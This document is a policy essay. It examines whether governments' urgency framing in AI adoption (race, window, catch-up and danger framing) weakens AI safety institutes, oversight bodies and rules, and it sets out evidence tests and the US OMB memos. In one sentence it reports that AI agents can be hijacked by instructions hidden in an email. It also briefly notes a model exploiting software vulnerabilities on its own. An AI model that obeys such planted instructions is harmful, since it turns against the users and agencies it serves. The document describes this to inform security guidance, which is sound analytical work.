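# Urgency framing in government AI adoption and its effect on safety institutions and policy

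## What urgency framing is and how its effect on safety work can be tested

Urgency framing means describing a policy so that delay appears to be the main danger. Governments often use it when they tell their civil services, armed forces and companies to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) quickly. Ministers and presidents argue that a rival will get ahead, that an opportunity will pass or that the country is already behind. Since 2023, some of the same governments have also set up public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and have written rules on how officials may use AI. It is disputed whether the urgency has harmed this safety work. Gilad Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that policymakers in many countries have come to believe they must give up safeguards to win.

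The complaint contains two claims. The first is that an adoption drive (a government programme to get AI into use quickly in the state, the armed forces or the economy) took something away from safety work. The second is that the language of urgency helped cause this. These claims are separate because a finance ministry can cut a testing budget in a year full of speeches about China for reasons unrelated to the speeches. Displacement, in the strict sense, is a loss of safety capacity or power that would not have happened without the adoption drive and its framing, which makes it much harder to show than a loss alone.

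### Framing

To frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", according to the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, reproduced in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. The selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what to do about it. The last of these matters most for budgets and rules.

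A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 disability claims a month and takes four months to decide each one. A supplier offers a tool that reads a file and drafts a decision within a minute, but in trials it got one file in fifty wrong. A minister who wants the tool can say that sick people are waiting four months for money they could have this week, that a neighbouring country already uses the software, and that the supplier's price holds only until June. These arguments make signing the contract seem the obvious remedy. An opponent can make testing first seem obvious by saying that the tool will get 200 claims wrong every month, that tired officials will approve its drafts unread, and that nobody has checked whether the errors fall on people with rare illnesses. All these claims can be true at once. They suggest different remedies because the minister ties the deadline to the waiting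 list, while the opponent focuses on the harm from mistakes.

Both versions come up in real meetings. In *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, Satariano and Kang describe a gathering of senior EU officials outside Brussels, where the bloc's new AI chief outlined ways to use the technology for economic gain while others raised its growing risks. Official documents tend to be more one-sided. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that policy reports by US state committees often presented AI as both unavoidable and revolutionary. That framing limited governance to managing the risks, and the reports rarely mentioned the option of slowing or refusing adoption.

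How far a frame moves opinion is less certain. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who see AI as a high risk are more in favour of regulating it, while political ideology made no difference. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who see AI mainly as an opportunity can also support legal rules, through their judgement of whether existing rules are adequate. Both works concern the public, and neither shows that a speech changed a minister's views or a budget line.

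### Four kinds of urgency

Race framing appeals to the risk that a rival, usually China, will get ahead. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, where the final generative AI rules of July 2023 dropped the draft's blanket licensing but kept algorithm filings and security assessments. He acknowledges that Chinese deliberations are closed to outsiders, so he has to infer motives from public statements and successive drafts. Researchers face a milder form of this problem with any government that does not publish its reasons.

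Window framing presents an opportunity as closing by a certain time. US Vice President JD Vance came close to this framing in Paris in 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", though he gave no date. People who want more governance also use window framing. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) urged those concerned with AI policy to act while the field was young and its methods still flexible, since political moods might later turn against them.

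Catch-up framing is based on the premise that a country is already behind. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) describes this framing among African governments, many of which hope that AI will let their countries skip stages of development, as mobile phones did. Safety then becomes "something of a luxury good" that can wait until basic needs are met. The paper objects that the most important AI risks for African countries are not far in the future.

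People who use danger framing also argue that time is short, but their reason is the harm AI may do, so they call for safeguards first. The standard example is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed in November 2023 at the first of a series of international AI summits. It warned of "substantial risks" from misuse and loss of control of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

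Speakers mix these freely. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two to three years, and also that a pause would hand power to adversaries. Abiri reads this as an encouragement to accelerate. But in a 2025 submission that Abiri quotes, Anthropic asked the US government both to remove barriers to rapid deployment and to build up its ability to assess powerful AI systems. A race can therefore serve as a reason to fund testing, and using the amount of race language to measure hostility to safety will give wrong results in such cases.

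### What there is to displace

The term safety institution covers three rather different things: testing institutes, oversight bodies and binding rules.

A testing institute is a public body that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists their usual tasks as testing models, red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) and developing national safety protocols.

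An oversight body, such as an auditor, inspector general or weapons test office, checks how government itself uses technology. Most of these bodies are far older than modern AI. A binding rule on AI is a law, regulation or order that somebody has to obey. One institution can fit more than one category. The EU's AI Office evaluates models much as a testing institute does, and also regulates the European AI market.

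The distinction between institutions and policy matters because each can weaken without the usual signs. A testing institute with no legal powers depends on funding, skilled staff and companies' willingness to give it access. An oversight body can keep its whole budget and still become less effective if its head starts reporting to the official whose programme it inspects. A rule has no budget to track, and a legislature can make it ineffective by moving a date or narrowing a definition.

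### Routes from hurry to weaker safety work

If urgent language in speeches leads to losses for safety work, such as budget cuts, it must do so through intermediate steps that someone could find in a record. At least five such steps are plausible.

An adoption programme can draw money and staff away from safety testing. Adoption programmes and testing laboratories both need people who understand AI models, and the pool is small. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 technical job listings in the US federal government since 2016, of which just over 1,600 mentioned AI. If a new deployment team hires from such a small pool, some of its recruits will probably be evaluators, even if nobody involved dislikes testing.

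A change in remit can leave a safety office with fewer systems to review, even if its staff and budget stay the same. In 2024, US agencies had to give extra attention to AI uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. In 2025, the test became whether the AI was "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings could match some of the records from the two years. Of the high-risk uses it could match, 85% kept their label and 32 lost it, more than half of them because they did not meet the new wording.

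Deadlines can reduce pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a system before its release or use. This testing comes near the end of a project, so any earlier delay leaves less time for it. When a minister has promised a launch date, the team can shorten the test, waive it or postpone it until after the launch. Brookings reports that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses deployed in US agencies in 2025 lacked some of the required information on risk measures. Reduced testing could explain that figure, but so could tests that were carried out and never documented.

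Officials can recast safety as a barrier. In 2025, for example, President Trump's White House called his predecessor's AI requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Once a government accepts this belief, the burden of proof shifts to a rule's defenders, who must show that it does not slow anyone down.

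The safety body can lose its independence. US agencies have chief AI officers who, according to Felt and Pan (2026) in *Governance of AI*, oversee governance, deployment and compliance together. An officer whose superiors count how many tools are launched has a reason to approve them. Combining these roles has some merit because a person who runs the systems also knows where they break, but it leaves nobody whose only job is to object. A safety body can also lose independence without a push for adoption. Araujo and colleagues note a worry that the testing institutes' productive closeness to the AI industry might affect their impartiality.

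### The Takshashila diagram

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, has tried to map the forces behind such changes as one system. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 31 July 2026) starts from the conclusion of the institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) that every major power chose innovation over safety. Reddy explains why that choice is so hard to reverse with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show how each factor raises or lowers the next until the chain returns to its start.

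The central concept is "creative insecurity", Mark Taylor's term in *The Politics of Innovation* for external threats that make rival groups within a country unite behind spending on science and technology. It drives two feedback loops. In the Build Race, insecurity leads to industrial policy, which attracts investment and raises capability. The other side sees the new capability and does the same, and everyone feels less secure than before. In the Sinking Floor, the same insecurity makes states unwilling to accept binding commitments. Their agreements become weaker, trust in the international regime falls, and states no longer find the regime reassuring.

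Only one loop, the Lagging Brake, pushes the other way. Harm becomes visible, the public demands oversight, and regulation follows. Reddy argues that the brake works late because harms surface slowly. It is also weak, because lobbying grows with investment and because cheap, capable models spread to thousands of users whom regulators can hardly reach. He thinks better monitoring can shorten the delay. A shocking event can too, as when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to exploit software vulnerabilities on its own and governments began to consider overseeing models before release.

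The diagram is useful mainly for showing the delay. If monitoring speeds up the brake, a government that deprives its testing institute of resources makes its own later correction slower, and the damage does not show until something goes wrong. The diagram is weak evidence of displacement because its arrows have no data behind them, and Reddy discloses that he used an AI model, Claude, to brainstorm it. It also deals with states, and has no arrow from insecurity to an individual agency's payroll or remit. The Build Race concerns building chips, data centres and models, not getting a welfare office to use them. Of the five routes above, the diagram comes closest to the recasting of safety as a barrier, and it includes almost nothing about the movement of staff or the pressure of deadlines.

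### Five measures, and two kinds of loss

David Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, a guide to drawing causal conclusions from single cases, insists that an account of change begins with "good snapshots at a series of specific moments". For safety institutions five measures make up the snapshot:

- Money: the budget, after inflation, and how many years of it the government has promised.
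- Staff: how many people work there, and how many of them can actually test a model or audit a system.
- Remit: which systems and which risks the institution may look at.
- Legal power: whether it can demand access, stop a release or impose a penalty.
- Freedom to publish: whether it can release an unwelcome finding without a minister's consent.

The measures can move in different directions, so combining them into one score would hide those differences. For example, a body's budget can double while it loses the right to examine a whole class of risk. The first testing institutes started with no legal powers, so they had none to lose. A government that promises such a body powers but never legislates has withheld a gain. This counts as displacement only if there is evidence that the law was on its way and that the adoption drive stopped it.

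Measures of money and staff must also be adjusted for workload. Suppose an inspectorate has £10 million, 50 staff and 40 government AI systems to check. Over the next three years, the government could cut the inspectorate's budget, or it could leave the budget alone and launch an adoption drive that increases the number of systems to 200.

| | At the start | After the budget cut | After the adoption drive |
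|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £10m | £6m | £10m |
| Staff | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Systems to check | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Money per system | £250,000 | £150,000 | £50,000 |

The cut is an absolute loss, and the newspapers will report it. The flat budget is a relative loss, but it reduces money per system by 80%, compared with 40% for the cut. The inspectorate would need £50 million to keep its funding per system constant. Even a rise to £12 million, which looks generous, would leave it with £60,000 per system.

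Such arithmetic can overstate the harm. Inspectors can reuse a test, so 200 copies of one transcription tool do not need 200 investigations. US agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, but Brookings attributes part of the growth to clearer instructions on what to report. Some of the new systems would also have arrived without an adoption drive, because suppliers add AI to software that agencies already buy. Only the growth that the drive caused can be blamed for displacing safety work. A testing institute's workload depends on how many frontier models companies release and how many dangers each might pose, so its capacity should not be measured against the number of government tools.

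### Rival explanations

A safety institution's losses may have causes other than urgency framing. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI as possible reasons why interest in AI safety fell after 2023. Only the last of these is an explanation based on urgency.

A change of government is the most obvious alternative explanation to urgency framing. New leaders discard their predecessors' projects, and may do so whatever language is in use. The United States helps separate the two explanations, because both parties have described AI as a race. In his farewell address of January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and he also called for safeguards. Days later his successor revoked his main AI order. If both presidents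 used race language, it cannot by itself have caused the revocation, although they may have meant different things by it. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that Democrats take over the congressional majority in January 2027. If Congress then passes safety rules while its members still talk about China, party will look like the stronger cause. This would be only a partial test, because the presidency does not change hands.

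General budget cuts can shrink a safety body even when nobody is targeting it. In early 2025 the US government cut its workforce, and recent hires were the easiest to dismiss because they were still on probation. Many AI specialists had joined less than a year before. Comparing a safety body's staffing with that of the rest of its ministry helps show whether the push for AI adoption contributed to its losses. The push explains little if a testing institute and the rest of its ministry each lost a tenth of their staff, but it explains more if the institute shrank while a deployment office in the same ministry was hiring.

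The effect of industry lobbying is harder to separate from that of urgency framing, because companies use the same frames as governments. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that state-level AI rules could weaken US competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. A minister who later repeats these arguments may have taken them from a company's submission or may already have held them. The order of events can sometimes show which. If a clause appears in a company's letter before any official has proposed it, that points to lobbying as the source, with urgency used to justify the request.

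Governments may also have sincerely changed their view of the risks. In that case, one would expect an official assessment, made before the cut, that gave reasons for the change. One would probably also see effort shift from some risks to others rather than fall overall. Interest in safety can also fade without any change of view. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in role-playing games about AI development, players who took strong early action on safety sometimes let their attention drift to other goals in later turns. This evidence comes from games rather than governments, but such drift can happen without a push for adoption.

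These explanations do not always compete. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) distinguishes rivals that exclude each other from coincident ones, which contribute independently to the same outcome, so proving one does not test the other. Budget cuts and an adoption drive can be coincident. A sincere change of view raises a different problem, because framing works by changing what people believe. Repeated speeches about an AI race may have led an official to sincerely believe that safety matters less.

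### What would count for and against

Collier sorts evidence by whether failing a test rules out a hypothesis and whether passing is enough to confirm it. Under his scheme, pieces of evidence about displacement that commentators often cite together carry very different weight.

If a speech about the AI race comes in the same year as a cut to a safety institution, that is what Collier calls a straw in the wind. It makes displacement slightly more likely but doesn't prove it. Timing also provides a hoop test, which a hypothesis must pass to remain possible. The institution must have lost its money or powers after the adoption drive began, because the drive can't have caused an earlier loss. Passing this test doesn't prove displacement either.

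A smoking gun would be a document that links urgency framing to a loss of safety work. A budget paper might transfer a named sum from testing to deployment, or a memo might waive a required check to meet a launch date. Failing to find such a document is only weak evidence that urgency had no effect, since officials seldom write such things down and publish them even less often. A document that is found may still mislead, because a minister who already wanted to close an office can use "we are in a race" as a pretext. The best way to guard against this is to compare two similar bodies under the same government and in the same budget round. If only the one standing in the way of the adoption drive loses out, party politics and general austerity cannot easily explain the difference.

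Three equally specific findings would count against displacement. The institution may have grown on all five measures, and faster than its workload, while the government's language was most urgent. It may have shrunk by the same proportion as its ministry. Or the same loss may have happened in a country whose government never spoke of a race, a window or a need to catch up.

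## The arguments for hurrying and the arguments against

A government could be right to hurry even if that displaces safety work, as long as waiting would do more damage than the checks prevent. People who favor hurrying argue that a state needs AI to do its own job well, and that a country that waits will lose to a rival. Both arguments often appear in the same speech, but they justify different kinds of haste.

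### A state that cannot use AI

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a government that cannot use AI will not be able to oversee the companies that build it. Its regulators would have to keep track of firms whose systems act faster than any inspector can read. A ministry without technical staff could not tell whether a supplier's system worked well, or whether the supplier had designed it to serve the supplier's own interests. Vaintrob thinks the US government is already behind. Private-sector job advertisements are four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and the Defense Department accounts for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. She expects the gap to grow, because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next system.

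Her argument about timing is less familiar. If agencies adopt slowly now, pressure to automate keeps building until a public failure or an emergency leads the government to demand AI everywhere at once. Agencies would then be installing stronger and more dangerous systems, from fewer suppliers, with staff who had never run a simpler one, and they would skimp on testing. Agencies that start now can learn while mistakes do less harm. This argument depends on a forecast that a crisis would produce a rush, but a crisis caused by AI might instead lead a government to switch systems off. Vaintrob also acknowledges that early practice does not guarantee caution, because steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks or make them want to automate more than they can safely handle.

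She also worries about haste for other reasons. Whoever controls a government's AI systems might use them to subvert its decisions, and other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Loud calls for adoption may produce weak tools and encourage officials to ignore security. Her remedies include properly funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US testing centre, and having agencies test advanced systems before using them in high-stakes work. But she would drop safeguards that achieve little, because agencies abandon burdensome ones in a crisis, when they most need safeguards.

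The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, put the case more urgently in September 2026 in *Leading in the Age of AI*. According to The National, its author, Keegan McBride, wants AI-based intelligence and simulation at the centre of government, so that ministers can see the likely effects of a policy before they commit to it. Blair used catch-up framing, warning that countries which fail to absorb a technological revolution suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage". But the institute also says that machines may inform leaders but cannot decide which risks to accept. Its advice to build AI into the machinery of government instead of running small experiments is hard to reconcile with Vaintrob's reasoning, because small experiments let an agency learn before mistakes become serious. Voters may not share the urgency, since 61% of Britons supported slowing AI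 development in a YouGov poll that The National also reports.

An adoption drive can also bring a testing institute more money. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, Mahmood (2026) calls for the federal government to buy AI faster. He also calls for $50–100 million a year for the US testing centre, which had received $30 million in total since 2024. Mahmood reports that some agencies are delaying or abandoning AI agents, systems that browse the web, run code and manage files with little supervision, because they have no clear guidance on securing them. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email, and guidance on preventing this would remove a good reason for agencies to wait.

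Mahmood's proposal would give the centre a larger budget and a different remit. Mahmood wants it to help American companies win the AI race and to oppose foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. Congress would bar it from diversity work, which in Mahmood's examples includes testing for discrimination and bias, so the centre could no longer test for those harms.

### The race argument in premises

Race framing offers a reason for haste that would hold even if the state itself gained little from AI. Abiri breaks the reasoning down into assumptions, which in plain words are:

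1. A rival that gets ahead in AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. Safety rules slow a country down enough to matter.
3. The delay costs more than the harm the rules would prevent.

The argument that a government should win first and regulate later depends on three premises. The first is that a lead lasts, because if leads vanish within months, there is never a secure moment to start regulating. The second is that rules slow a country down, because otherwise it gains nothing by scrapping them. The third is that scrapping them does less harm than the delay would, because otherwise the country ends up worse off even if it wins.

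The argument for hurrying is also about the companies that build frontier models. It can justify skipping a check in a benefits office only with the added claim that the office's use of AI helps the country stay ahead. Senator Cruz's complaint about European-style rules, for instance, does not include that claim.

### Does a lead last?

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes mainly from Stanford University's AI Index. On a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. That figure probably overstates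 the convergence, since the best models were approaching full marks and had little room to pull ahead. All these figures cover one short period, and the gap could widen again.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that AI knowledge spreads between competitors, which is a reason leads might keep shrinking. Developers publish papers, hire each other's researchers and train models on the outputs of competing ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same type, R1. On this account, a leader who speeds up also speeds up the follower. Arbel and Tokson add that no event comparable to the Moon landing in the space race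 would settle this one unless one country permanently disabled the other.

Defenders can reply that some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can download. Frontier AI runs on such chips, so part of an AI lead might last as long. An AI system able to improve its own successors could also turn a few months' lead into a growing one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, though their view is also a forecast. They expect diminishing returns and think that hardware and electricity would still set limits.

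The lead that matters may be in adoption rather than in models. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that power comes from using AI throughout the economy, and that China may be years ahead in this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports part of this argument. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread the technology through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that many Americans imagine as the prize. *AI as Normal Technology* similarly holds that AI has an impact only when people turn new capabilities into applications and those applications spread, and that each stage has its own speed limit.

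A lead in using AI could well outlast a lead in building models, because trained staff and reorganised offices are hard to copy. If so, a lasting advantage is more plausible for government adoption than for frontier models, where politicians usually assume it. However, Klaassen and McDonald's evidence is largely about industrial robots, automated ports and hospital software, and shows little about how well a ministry uses a language model.

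### Do safety rules slow a country down?

Abiri collects cases in which oversight saved time. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out products under supervision, and it authorised those firms 40% faster than usual. IBM reported that common standards for recording the origin of data cut by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data for use. American drug reviews also became faster under a law that set fees and deadlines. China also regulates AI, though opponents of rules describe it as an unrestrained rival. A security assessment under its 2023 rules held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months.

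These cases are weaker than they look. Firms apply to join a sandbox and the regulator chooses among them, so those admitted may have been better prepared than the rest. IBM was reporting on its own programme. The Baidu delay undermines the idea that only Western companies face regulatory burdens, but it also shows that a safety assessment can hold a company up for half a year. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

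*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against licensing AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines, because a delayed approval would hold up a model's many safe uses along with the dangerous ones. Licensing would also favour large companies, which could afford lawyers that small ones could not. The objection is strong against a licence that blocks every use of a model, but much weaker against incident reports or audits. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) agrees that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term, but denies that safer AI must mean slower AI, because some policies reduce risk with little effect on innovation.

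Klaassen and McDonald go further and argue that fast adoption depends on safeguards. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. People resist using tools they distrust, so independent evaluation and protection for workers should speed adoption. But Klaassen and McDonald attribute Chinese trust largely to decades in which technology improved daily life, in a country with weaker protection for privacy and civil liberties. If people come to trust AI after it has served them well, a government could reasonably start with useful tools and let trust follow. It would still need to test those tools, since a public failure would destroy the trust they were meant to build.

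### An invented example: a three-week test

How much delay a test causes depends on what has to wait for it. The numbers in this example are invented, except that the 17-week lead roughly matches the four months between o1 and R1. Suppose developers in the leading country release a new generation of models every 13 weeks. The rival's developers work at the same pace, 17 weeks behind, and do no safety testing. The leading country then introduces a three-week test.

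| How the test runs | Lead after 1 release | Lead after 3 releases | Lead after 6 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 17 weeks | 17 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Once only | 14 weeks | 14 weeks | 14 weeks |
| At every release, while all other work stops | 14 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 week behind |
| At every release, while developers build the next model | 14 weeks | 14 weeks | 14 weeks |
| At every release, during three weeks of other launch preparations | 17 weeks | 17 weeks | 17 weeks |

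If all other work stops for the test, each generation takes 16 weeks instead of 13. The lead shrinks by three weeks every time, and the rival is ahead by the sixth release, nearly two years later. Defenders of the race argument who fear this outcome have done the arithmetic correctly for that case. If developers instead work on the next model during the test, every release comes three weeks late, but the delays do not add up. If the test takes place during preparations that would last three weeks anyway, it causes no delay unless the testers find a fault.

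The table also assumes that the rival keeps to its own timetable. If Arbel and Tokson are right that followers learn from each release, holding a model back for three weeks also delays the rival, and the lead may barely change. But a serious fault could take months to repair, which would use up most of a 17-week lead. The developer would then have to weigh the lost lead against whatever harm the fault would do if the model were released without the repair.

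### Does delay cost more than the harm?

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has asserted this premise outright. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system follows human intentions. Anyone checking this claim would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that no legitimate authority has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. In established safety engineering, legislators and regulators set a limit on risk on society's behalf, and engineers then show whether a system stays within it. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, did this kind of analysis for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit of about one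 death a year for every 10,000 people, the level people accept in ordinary life, and a design target far below it. Engineers now grade safety functions on four levels, from the lowest, where a function may fail up to one time in ten when needed, to the highest, where it may fail no more than once in 10,000.

Khlaaf and Myers West claim that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have let the race with China replace such limits. Anyone who treats falling behind as the overriding danger can accept almost any failure rate. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse developers of changing what safety terms mean. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets, when they should show whether a system meets a target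 set by somebody else. They see a similar weakness in general tests of a model's abilities, which cannot show whether the model will work in a specific weapon or command post.

This criticism extends to testing institutes. Khlaaf and Myers West name Britain's AISI among the bodies that evaluate capabilities in this way. If they are right, an institute could gain money and staff and still do little to make deployed systems safe. Their standard may be too demanding for general models, since a fixed failure rate suits a valve or a brake better than a system with thousands of uses. By their reasoning, though, such a model should not be used in safety-critical work until somebody can say how often it fails there.

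Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, asks for evidence from the people who want to slow AI development. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, he replied in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. An Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Castro argues that no historical record or empirical model supports any such figure, and that extinction would require a long chain of uncertain events. He wants governments and companies to test for dangerous capabilities and to improve containment, monitoring and cybersecurity while development continues, and he expects more capable AI to supply better tools for this work. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025) likewise favored incident monitoring and audits of high-risk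 systems over a ban.

Castro's objection applies to the other side of the comparison too, because a claim about how much a month's delay would harm national security also needs evidence. When both quantities are so uncertain, it makes sense to run a short test to gather information before taking a serious risk. Castro's remedies begin with testing, so his argument doesn't support a government cutting a testing institute to save time.

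Racing may also increase the harm. In a cycle of mutual alarm like Reddy's Build Race, Arbel and Tokson argue, commanders come under pressure to hand decisions to machines because machines are faster. They accept that an American lead has some value, but ask governments to weigh it against its drawbacks, as governments do with medicines and cars.

Most government uses of AI call for a smaller calculation. The hypothetical benefits office discussed earlier receives 10,000 claims a month and is considering a tool that gets one file in fifty wrong. A three-week test would leave about 7,000 claims in the old, slow process. If the test led to repairs that halved the error rate, it would prevent 100 wrong decisions in every month of use. Whether to run the test depends on how much worse a wrong decision is than a late one, not on competition with China.

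### How race language became an argument against rules

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

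The argument was soon used to resist regulation as well. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook users' data was misused. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. Zuckerberg's prepared notes, which Abiri quotes, included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The senators were concerned about privacy and market power, and hardly at all about the dangers of advanced AI models.

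Think tanks and lobbyists took the argument for hurrying further. In ITIF's (2019) announcement of the report *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Castro, a co-author, contrasted economic growth and global competitiveness with "speculative concerns". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, lists three proposals in Congress that opponents attacked with the race argument: a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

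People have also used race language to argue for restrictions. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls the next year. These hurt some American companies, and the chipmaker Nvidia called such controls misguided. AI Now sees this as a second phase, in which governments went beyond leaving the industry alone and supported it with subsidies and investment.

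In 2024 opponents of mandatory pre-deployment testing cited competition with China. California's SB 1047 was the first US proposal to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI's submission to the White House for America's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, linked every proposal to China.

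Officials used the argument similarly, sometimes to defend decisions already made. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. A week later his AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that R1 showed the revocation had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. The timing makes it very unlikely that R1 caused the decision, although a broader fear of China may have contributed.

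Companies cited competition with China to oppose particular rules years before the White House made the race the opening theme of its AI plan. That fits the explanation that officials borrowed the argument from industry, but senators and generals had their own reasons to worry about China. Transformer discloses a stake in the dispute, since its main funder supported two research organisations that Transformer links to Biden's China policy. The argument does not always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but it never became law.

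## United States civil agencies: orders to adopt faster and the risk rules that stayed

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, wrote the AI safety rules for federal civil agencies both before and after an adoption drive, so the two sets can be compared directly. In March 2024, under President Biden, it told the heads of federal departments how to manage the risks of AI. In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced those instructions with a memo whose title begins with "Accelerating". The memo kept most of the earlier safeguards but made several narrower or easier to avoid.

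### From the Biden order to "Winning the Race"

Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation did not cancel what agencies had already done under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. OMB's 2024 instructions therefore stayed in force for another ten weeks.

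On 23 January Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), subtitled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In it he promised to "solidify our position as the global leader in AI". He also ordered a review of the policies he had inherited and commissioned an action plan. The urgency here is fairly mild, because the order treats the United States as already leading, so the country only has to stay ahead.

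In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The White House (2025) presented them as a way for agencies to catch up. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said that agencies had a "widening gap in adopting AI" and blamed unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB told agencies that they must "lean forward" on adoption and ensure "speedy deployment". In the memo's opening guidance, OMB mentions American dominance once, names no rival, and mainly targets bureaucratic requirements and wasted money. It also warns agencies not to pursue rapid innovation at the expense of the American people.

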